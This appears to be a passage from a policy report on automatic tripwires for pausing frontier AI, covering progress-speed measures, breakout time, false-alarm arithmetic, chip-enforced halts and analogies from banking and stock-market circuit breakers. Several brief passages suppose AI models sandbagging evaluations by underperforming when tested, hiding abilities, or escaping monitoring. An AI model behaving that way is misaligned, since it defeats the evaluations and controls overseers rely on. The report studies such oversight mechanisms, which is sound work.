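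An incident trigger also gives staff a reason to call an escape a glitch, since reporting it could stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. California's law partly addresses this. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks, requires anonymous reporting channels and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, though a fine of that size is small compared with the cost of a long halt.

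### The speed of progress

The speed of AI progress matters because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If they came to do nearly all of it, each generation might build the next faster than people could check it. A tripwire on speed would stop work when progress exceeded some rate, even if no model had failed a test. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress compressed into one is one such trigger.

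Measuring the speed of AI progress requires a scale with equal steps, like a thermometer's. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent on a benchmark might reflect a much larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 80 to 90. Progress that doubles in speed on one index may therefore show no acceleration on another. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, so a tripwire tied to the fourth might never have fired.

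The signal can also arrive late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast as before. That estimate compares two years of results with the two years before them. A tripwire that waited for equally good evidence would have fired long after the acceleration began.

A quicker tripwire would react to single models, which can be misleading. Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's earlier trend, and one analysis of the jump was titled *Over eight months of progress in two*. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was about one point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error and less than a month of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. A reader of the analysis concluded that Mythos had probably not accelerated Anthropic's research much, but suggested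 that Opus 4.7 might have kept to the trend only because it learned from Mythos.

Even with close access to a company, it can be hard to measure how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. For OpenAI, METR estimated that loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in measured capabilities. A tripwire on loss would have fired and one on capabilities might not have, and researchers do not agree on which would have been right.

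Some proposals avoid the difficulty by measuring the inputs to progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026) work out the last of these in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company would publish each category's share of compute about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent.

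Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if a company tried to cheat, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be precise enough for a tripwire, but the method would still measure effort, so a company that found a better algorithm could speed up while its share of compute stayed the same.

### Breakout time

All these triggers have to fire early enough for someone to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem by aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Arms controllers call this interval breakout time. Some supporters of an AI pause want to define the permitted level of AI similarly, by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to advance from that level to a gravely dangerous system.

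Models help to build their successors, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability may take less time than going from 60 to 80 did. A model at 80 per cent could be harmless and still leave inspectors too little time to catch a cheat. The proposal therefore aims for a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope of getting at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

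Breakout time depends on chips as well as models. An agreement that allowed a stronger model but kept clusters small could leave the same breakout time as one that allowed a weaker model and clusters twice the size. If somebody published a training method that halved the computation needed, the authorities would have to tighten one of the limits, perhaps by destroying the weights of models they had previously allowed. They might have to destroy some weights at the outset, since supporters of such an agreement think AI could be fully automating its own development within one or two years.

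This definition fits the purpose of a halt better than a fixed score does. Its weakness as a tripwire is that breakout time is a forecast. In Iran's case, negotiators turned the one-year goal into limits that inspectors could check, including a 300-kilogram cap on the stockpile of low-enriched uranium. Physicists could calculate how long a given number of centrifuges would need to enrich that stockpile further. Nobody can make the equivalent calculation for AI as confidently. A self-executing rule could enforce limits on chips and models based on a breakout forecast, but people would have to set those limits and keep revising them.

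### How many alarms would be true?

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of the models developers test are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, are true.

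A second test with the same accuracy can improve this if its errors are independent of the first test's. A rule could stop work only when both tests fire, or when either one does.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped, out of 20 | Safe models stopped, out of 980 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both tests must fire | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Either test is enough | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% |

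Requiring two tests to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses 19 per cent of dangerous models, while a single test misses 10 per cent. In the earlier worked example, a halt brought a gain of 40 after a true alarm and a loss of 10 after a false one. On those figures, a single test would gain 230 over the 1,000 models, and requiring two to agree would gain about 620. But if stopping a dangerous model brought a gain of more than about 260, or 26 times the loss from a false alarm, the single test would be better. People who expect a catastrophe should therefore accept many false alarms.

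With one test, 73 per cent of alarms are false, which is close to the 80 per cent at which a rigid rule stops being better than never halting. With the same stakes and test accuracy, the rule would do more harm than good if fewer than about 1.4 per cent of models were dangerous.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A safe model has a 95 per cent chance of passing one round of testing, but only about a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) of passing thirty independent rounds, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79 per cent. A developer that tests several models a year, at several stages of training and for several dangers, could reach thirty rounds quickly. If an alarm required two independent tests to agree in the same round, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty rounds would fall to about 7 per cent.

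These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but tests of the same model seldom are. Two biology tests may draw on the same published material, and a model that has memorised it will score too high on both. The same staff may run both tests with the same tools and give up at the same point. If a model detects that it is being tested and underperforms, it will probably do so on every test. Using different teams and methods would help, but errors caused by the model itself could still affect all the results.

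If half of each test's false alarms came from a cause that affects both tests, such as memorised material, about 25 safe models in 1,000 would set off both, up from two or three. Only about four in ten double alarms would then come from dangerous models. If the misses also shared a cause, letting either test trigger a halt would catch fewer dangerous models than the table shows. In the extreme case, the second test would catch none that the first had missed.

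Shared causes also change the effect of repeating a test. If a safe model fails because of some lasting quirk, it will fail every round, while most safe models pass every round. Fewer developers would then face a false alarm, but a rule that lifted the halt after a passed retest would help those who did only if the second test was different enough that the quirk didn't affect it.

The rates in these examples are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. A hospital can check a cancer test against patients whose illness later became clear, but developers have no large collection of models known to be dangerous against which to check a tripwire. They can train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it, but a model that learned to hide an ability without being trained to might do so differently.

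### What a precise trigger gives up

A precise trigger is easier to enforce than a vague one. An inspector, a court or a piece of software can check whether a training run passed 10²⁶ operations more easily than whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The developer also can't reinterpret the number when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic could with its thresholds.

A developer can also satisfy it more easily without being safe. Faced with that line, the developer could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and put its effort into better algorithms. Under a limit on loss, it could do more reinforcement learning. Under a limit on the share of compute for capabilities research, it could rent chips elsewhere or label the work as something else, two of the evasions that worry Dean and Larsen most. They point out that such evasion can happen without outright deception, because staff with a target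 to meet will tend to resolve every doubtful case in whichever way helps meet it.

Anthropic's answer to Pachocki is to combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it could escape monitoring and how much of the work on new systems AI does, and to have independent evaluators inside the company. A developer would find it harder to get around all of these measures than a single number. But they will sometimes conflict, and then someone has to weigh them unless a formula has set the weights in advance. Such a formula would give the developer a new number to aim at.

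Evaluators could also keep their exact questions secret, so developers couldn't train models to pass them. Rivals then couldn't check whether the test was hard enough or had stayed the same from one model to the next, so they would have to trust the evaluators.

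## Could computer chips enforce a halt?

A tripwire can fire on time without stopping training. At OpenAI in September 2026, a training run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. One proposed remedy is to build the stopping mechanism into the training chips. Frontier developers need tens of thousands of these chips and buy most of them from a few companies, so a design change would eventually reach nearly every developer, including any that never promised to halt.

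Every existing mechanism for stopping chips needs someone to order the halt, and those that would work without a new order are still proposals.

| Mechanism | Status | Who holds the key | How fast it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre shutdown | Exists | The operator, perhaps under government orders | Seconds to hours | Undeclared data centres and personal computers |
| Power cut | Exists | The electricity supplier | When backup power runs out | Sites that generate their own power |
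| Off-switch in the chip | Proposal | The manufacturer or a government | Seconds, if the chip is connected | Chips already sold and chips kept offline |
| Location check | In early use | Nobody, since it only reports | Does not stop chips | Chips outside the scheme |
| Expiring licence | Proposal | A licensing authority | When the current licence runs out | Chips without the licensing firmware or hardware |
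| Hardware-enabled guarantee | Concept | Whoever sets the rules in advance | As soon as work would break a rule | Existing chips, unless someone retrofits them |

### Switches that a person must press

The operator of a data centre can already end the jobs on its chips or cut their power. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded 35 measures by how ready the technology is. They gave data-centre controls their top grade, meaning that these controls face no technological obstacle. How quickly an operator can stop a run depends on preparation. OpenAI built its Control Room to act within seconds of a decision, but its staff took hours to stop the September run.

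An electricity supplier can also disconnect a data centre, although large sites usually have backup generators. A power cut stops everything in the building, including the work of customers who have nothing to do with the alarm.

A government could order either kind of shutdown if it knew where the chips were. Barnett and colleagues expect an emergency shutdown to be fairly straightforward as long as the dangerous system runs only in data centres. If copies had spread to personal computers, it is unclear whether anyone could shut them all down. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid, which would itself do a great deal of harm.

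In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes shutdown procedures rather than a physical switch. Developers, regulators and world leaders would each have a quick way to order a halt. They would practise by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who did not comply. The drills would test whether the procedures work, but not whether a minister would order a halt that might last for months.

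An off-switch built into a chip would let someone disable it remotely. Such a switch could work within seconds on a connected chip, and officials would not need to find the building where the chip was kept. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, says that its products contain no such switch. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a US lawmaker's 2025 proposal to restrict whether an AI chip can start up.

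All these switches are fail-open. If nobody gives the order, or the order doesn't arrive, the chips keep running.

### A licence that expires

An expiring licence is fail-closed, meaning the chip stops unless someone renews its permission to run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes offline licensing, a version of the expiring licence that would work even on chips with no internet connection.

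1. A national regulator or treaty body decides how much computation a chip may do under one licence.
2. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, counts the operations. A dedicated circuit could do the same job.
3. Before the budget runs out, the operator applies for a new licence, online or by exchanging physical media.
4. The authority checks, for example, where the chip is, who owns it and whether the owner has followed safety rules.
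5. If the authority approves, it issues a digitally signed licence. The chip verifies the signature and adds to its budget.
6. If no valid licence arrives, the chip shuts down or becomes extremely slow once it has used up the budget.

The chip in the earlier compute example could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, so a week's budget would be about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

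If a training run needs a licence that expires, inaction halts it. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to do anything, and one member is ill. Two members want to halt a training run and two want it to continue. If the board controls an off-switch, it lacks the votes to press it, so training continues. If the board issues licences instead, it lacks the votes to renew them, and training stops when they expire.

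An expiring licence makes it harder to avoid a halt by delaying the decision. An official who wants work to continue after an alarm has to sign a renewal, and others can later ask why. But a minister who fears losing a technological lead could still sign every week. An expiring licence therefore belongs at the third step of the scale from discretion to automatic halts, where work stops by default and a named person can prevent it. Rivals have to judge whether that person would withhold the signature.

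Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approvals might be automatic under normal conditions, with refusals for high-risk cases. This would save a lot of paperwork, but chips would keep running unless somebody intervened, much as they do with an off-switch. To keep the benefit of an expiring licence, a person would have to approve every renewal, perhaps with one signature for a whole cluster.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can halt work. With weekly licences, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ more operations after officials decided to stop it, or about a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ operations. Daily licences would reduce this to about 3 per cent of the run.

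Short licences also make accidental halts more likely. If the authority's computers failed for two days, every chip on a daily licence would stop. Operators could protect themselves by renewing a weekly licence every day, so that they always had a reserve of at least six days. But the authority would then have to wait at least six days for a deliberate halt to take effect. To halt chips faster without shortening the reserve, it would also need an off-switch.

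Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a firmware version could be ready within a year and that manufacturers could add it to existing chips through an update. They cite as a precedent Intel's On Demand service, which can activate features of Xeon processors remotely. However, they rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic about hardware controls, which they place in their lowest category, for technologies without working prototypes.

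The two assessments mostly concern different users. A firmware licence might not restrain a determined government, but it could help a company that wanted to bind itself. Managers who decided to continue without permission would need engineers to tamper with thousands of chips, and some of those engineers might report it.

### A processor that checks the rule

A more ambitious design would enforce a rule without asking an official for permission each time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how these devices, known as flexHEGs, might support agreements between states. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how one could enforce a limit on training compute:

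1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, smaller processor, the guarantee processor.
2. The parties agree on a rule, for example that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and load it into the guarantee processor.
3. During training, the guarantee processor monitors the chip's instructions and data. It attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it.
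4. The receipts travel with the results from chip to chip. Added together, they give the total computation since the model's random starting point.
5. If the run is about to exceed the limit, the guarantee processor stops it.
6. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device can disable itself.

This halt is self-executing because nobody has to make a decision when the run reaches the limit. How reversible the halt is depends on who can change the rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a governing body authorise updates, and that body could lift a halt by approving a higher limit. Aarne and Petrie also consider agreements that add discretionary enforcement to fixed rules.

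A guarantee processor can only enforce rules about things it can measure. It might count operations, limit the size of a dataset or check a model's architecture, but none of these shows whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A rule based on operation counts would have the same false and missed alarms as any other compute threshold. The parties could instead require a signed certificate from an evaluation team before a run continued. The team would then in effect decide whether to halt, and the hardware would enforce its decision.

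FlexHEGs do not yet exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect them to need several years of research, followed by new chip designs or a way to retrofit old chips.

Rivals would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose independent tests of every guarantee processor and a detailed examination of a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of the sample including at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Examining three in every thousand would raise this to about 95 per cent.

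Countries that could not agree on a single design might use two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and lock the device if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent, which they do not think would rule out the idea.

### Knowing where the chips are

Inspectors cannot visit a data centre they don't know about, so most plans for a halt depend on tracking chips. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends the message, the chip can be no more than about 100 kilometres away by fibre.

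*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the method had been demonstrated on NVIDIA's H100 chips by May 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). This is usually enough to identify the chip's country but not the building it is in.

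On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as in the single cluster described earlier. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will begin.

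In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled location tracking their lowest grade, which this deployment makes partly out of date. But they were referring to secure features of the chip itself, and Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

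On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The Senate bill as introduced would have required built-in location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. Companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or in the wrong place, and stronger protections would have followed in a later phase, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The current version seems looser. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*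 (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip as possible methods.

None of these requirements would make a chip stop working. If a chip went missing, an official would receive a report and decide what to do. The Act also applies to chips that leave the country, so it would not affect the clusters American developers use at home. The Act could still help with a later halt, because governments would have better records of where exported chips went.

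The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA staff had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. NVIDIA's announcement later that month is better evidence than either statement, and it suggests that at least a basic version is feasible.

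### What a wider halt would need

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that hardware alone could not sustain a pause. Governments would also have to track chips, manufacturing equipment and cloud customers, and pass laws on exports and production. Each part would need rules, enforcement and checks. They compare this to income tax, where a tax code sets the rates, employers withhold money from wages and auditors look for evasion.

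Al Ramiah and colleagues consider two other technical controls besides licences and flexHEGs. The first is a limit on the connections between chips, which would make large clusters harder to build. It could be ready in less than a year, but developers are getting better at training models across weakly connected sites. The second is model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an outside body holds the key needed to release them. This would let hardware enforce a halt on releases, but the developer could still use the model internally. They estimate that model locking would take one to five years to develop. They also acknowledge that the political will and the institutions for a pause may not be in place.

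Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, consider a broader range of measures, including whistleblower protection and bans on some kinds of research. Of their 35 measures, 15 have high technological readiness, 12 medium and 8 low. Governments could start tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres now. The low-readiness measures include hardware controls, software that monitors what chips are doing, and restrictions on consumer computers.

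They then examine five plans for halting or restricting AI. All five need substantial control over compute, and most depend on technology that is not ready. One plan largely avoids the problem by stopping the production of new AI chips. The factories are large, fragile and few, so rival states could check the closures for themselves. Existing chips would keep running, though. Barnett and colleagues thought a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. That looks optimistic given how quickly better algorithms are reducing the compute a strong model needs.

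### The case against built-in controls

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over an alleged backdoor in its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued against off-switches in general and objected to controls that could disable chips "without user knowledge and consent". NVIDIA had an obvious commercial reason to reassure its customers, but the argument should still be addressed on its merits.

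One objection is that a switch built into hardware is a permanent weakness that an attacker might find. NVIDIA prefers software that users control. Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The chip was part of a US government encryption scheme from the 1990s that would have given officials access to private communications. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar objection to location checks in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that signal-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This reply addresses concerns about spying better than concerns about security flaws.

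The objection about consent is weaker against an expiring licence, because buyers would know about the licence when they bought the chip. The security objection still applies, but the risk is different. Someone who stole the key to an off-switch could shut down other people's chips, while someone who stole a licensing key could only grant permission to run them, which could undermine a halt but not directly cause one. The licensing office would also be a single point of failure, since a long enough breakdown would stop every chip that depended on it. A second office with its own equipment would make this less likely, but would add another key to protect.

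Reber also pointed out that NVIDIA's processors are in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems, so a careless shutdown could put lives at risk. Governments could exempt these devices and apply controls only to the data-centre chips used for frontier AI. But a hospital might still rent those chips through a cloud company. A more precise halt would stop training but let people keep using existing models. Barnett and colleagues treat restrictions on training and on use as separate capacities. Cutting the power would stop both, but a flexHEG might be able to tell training from use.

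Whoever holds the key would gain considerable power over everyone who needs the chips. A government could refuse a licence to a foreign competitor or a domestic critic and call it a safety measure. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the guarantee processors for another, it might deliberately build in flaws in the licensing mechanism that let it restrict the other's chips unexpectedly. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require far more intrusion.

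Several parties could share the power to renew a licence. Suppose three parties do, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing without good reason and a 60 per cent chance of refusing after a true alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that the licence lapses depends on how many of them must approve its renewal.

| Approvals needed to renew | Chance of an unjustified halt | Chance of a halt after a true alarm |
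|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 94% |
| Any two | Under 1% | 65% |

Requiring all three key-holders to approve before the chips can keep running makes a halt more certain, but lets any one of them stop everybody's work. If only two must approve, no single key-holder can do this, but the chips would keep running after about a third of true alarms. The key-holders might also give way to the same political pressure, and sharing the power would then achieve less than these figures suggest.

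Finally, new hardware would take years to replace the chips already in use, although rapid growth in the number of chips would shrink the older ones' share. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI compute would increase tenfold in the two years from mid-2025. If that rate continued after manufacturers began to build in the controls, uncontrolled chips would provide only a tenth of total compute two years later. But that tenth would equal the whole world's AI compute on the day of the change, enough to train any model that existed then, and better algorithms would let the chips' owners train stronger ones. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest registering older AI chips and watching for stockpiles. This could begin before the new hardware is ready, and Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start soon because it will become harder over time.

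## How have automatic triggers worked in other fields?

Very few AI halts have been automatic, so most of the evidence on how such rules perform comes from other fields. Bank supervisors, stock exchanges and the US Congress have used triggers that require or carry out a response when a number crosses a set threshold. Officers watching for nuclear attack and the boards that oversee medical trials also rely on alarms, but people decide how to respond.

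### Banks that ran short of capital

When a US bank fails and can't repay its insured depositors, a national insurance fund covers the loss. Supervisors once had wide discretion over when to act against a weak bank. In 1991 GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 72 cases and concluded that supervisors should have been tougher in 37 of them.

Congress removed part of this discretion the same year, with rules known as prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the thresholds. A bank is undercapitalised if its total capital falls below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or if it fails either of two narrower measures. It must then produce a plan to restore its capital. Restrictions tighten if total capital falls below 6 per cent. If a bank's tangible equity, the most solid kind of capital, is 2 per cent of its assets or less, regulators must generally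 close it within 90 days.

The rules faced their first severe test in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the thresholds and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without setting off the trigger, so it caught about 92 per cent of failures. It also gave few clear false alarms, since only 30 of the 569 banks were open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

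But the trigger fired too late to prevent losses to the insurance fund from any of the 270 banks that failed after crossing a threshold. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent at banks that failed without crossing one. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rules reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

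Capital is a late signal because a bank's loans go bad before the losses appear in its capital. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, bad loans made up 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 per cent at comparable healthy banks. An AI tripwire that waits for a finished model to fail a test could have the same weakness, since by then the weights exist and someone could steal them.

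The rule relied on late information. Supervisors often had earlier warnings but were slow to act on them. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. Yet half of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, also found that examiners often acted too late to reverse a bank's decline.

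Regulators seldom overrode the rule openly, and before the crisis GAO found that they generally applied it as written. But some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks with too little capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Frontier AI developers are also few and large, so a government might be tempted to show them the same leniency.

GAO's figures may understate the benefits of the rules, because a bank that raised capital to stay above the threshold would not be among the 569. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, said banks often held extra capital for this reason. Regulators also said the rules helped state officials close failing banks despite pressure to wait.

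The trigger did not activate in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within two days of each other. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), one key capital ratio had been 12 per cent at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and 10 per cent at Signature at the end of 2022, both well above the requirements. The danger came from rapid growth, poor risk management and a reliance on uninsured deposits, which customers could withdraw quickly. An early estimate put the cost to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion, but a second GAO report, also titled *Bank Supervision* (2024), gave a net loss of $3.2 billion.

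Discretion did no better. Examiners had raised concerns about Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank since 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC took action against Signature the day before it closed. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's guidance on when to take stronger action was often vague. Federal Reserve officials defended the guidance, saying that more specific criteria could leave examiners too little freedom to respond to new risks.

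GAO asked Congress to add triggers based on things other than capital, such as poor management or exposure to interest rates. Federal Reserve officials said they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages. FDIC officials thought more triggers would help, but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. After the 2008 crisis, Congress had already required the Federal Reserve to write rules for earlier intervention. The Federal Reserve proposed some in 2012 but had not completed them by late 2024.

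### Stock markets that stop trading

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading when an index falls too far in one day. Exchanges intend the pause to give traders time to think and to find buyers. In theory, it could also cause the panic it is meant to prevent, a problem economists call the magnet effect. Traders who fear being locked in may sell early as the index approaches the threshold, and their selling may trigger the halt.

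China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A rise or fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the first threshold at 1.12 p.m. and the second at 1.33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9.42 and 9.58 a.m., the second about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January, after four trading days.

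The regulator said the breaker had made the market more volatile, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Some observers thought the thresholds were too low, since the breaker would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

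The best evidence on whether traders rushed comes from second-by-second records of Chinese index futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date). In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared the four days with a period before the breaker existed, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered it. As a halt approached, sudden price jumps became more likely and more traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of standing offers did not change. Jumps did not increase in this way in the earlier period. However, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall in price did not rise as a halt approached, so the magnet effect appeared only in extreme movements, and four days is a small sample.

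US stock exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices fall too far, in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. They have since raised and lowered its thresholds. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history.

| Date | What happened | Size of the fall that stops trading |
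|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Exchanges set thresholds of 250 and 400 points | About 12% and 19% |
| January 1997 | Exchanges raise them to 350 and 550 points | About 5.4% and 8.5% |
| October 1997 | The breaker fires for the first time and closes the market early | 4.5% and 7.2% |
| 1998 | Exchanges switch to percentages | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| May 2010 | The Dow falls about 9% and rebounds within minutes, without a halt | Unchanged |
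| 2012 | Exchanges lower the thresholds and use the broader S&P 500 index | 7%, 13% and 20% |

Officials came to regard the October 1997 trading halt as a false alarm. The Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found little evidence that the market had run short of buyers. In 2010 the circuit breaker did not halt trading, and the exchanges later concluded that it should have.

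The 1997 error also shows how a fixed threshold can go out of date. Share prices had risen, so a fall of the same number of points was a much smaller percentage, and the trigger had become too sensitive. AI compute thresholds become too lax over time, because better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute.

The current breaker fired four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent from the previous close, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. On 16 March this happened one second after the market opened. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange still halted related futures by hand, about a minute after each trigger, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the gaps.

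The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were exchanges and trading firms, including the bodies that run the breaker, so its conclusion deserves some caution. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed results: prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume rose and more people bought the shares that had fallen furthest.

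Researchers also disagree about whether American traders rushed to sell. The Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7 per cent, and that it never reached the second threshold of 13 per cent on the other days. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) used a model to predict that volatility and trading would rise sharply near a threshold, and found evidence that they do.

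The design of the breakers may explain some of the difference between the two countries. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. In the United States, the first two are six points apart and each causes only a short pause. The American breaker of October 1997 was more like the Chinese one, with thresholds close together and an early closure at the second. The Working Group reports a view that this design may have encouraged selling. Similarly, a developer that expects a long halt has more reason to rush out a release or finish a training run beforehand than one that expects a short pause.

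### Budget cuts that Congress could cancel

In 1985, the US Congress set yearly limits on the government's deficit, the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue. If the projected deficit was too large, a procedure called sequestration would cut spending automatically. The president would issue an order, and most non-exempt programmes would lose a uniform percentage of their money.

Phil Gramm, one of the senators behind the law, told a Senate committee in 2011 that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester," meaning the automatic spending cuts (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process*, 2025). The threat of cuts was supposed to make politicians compromise, so, like Kahn's doomsday machine, it had failed if anyone had to carry it out.

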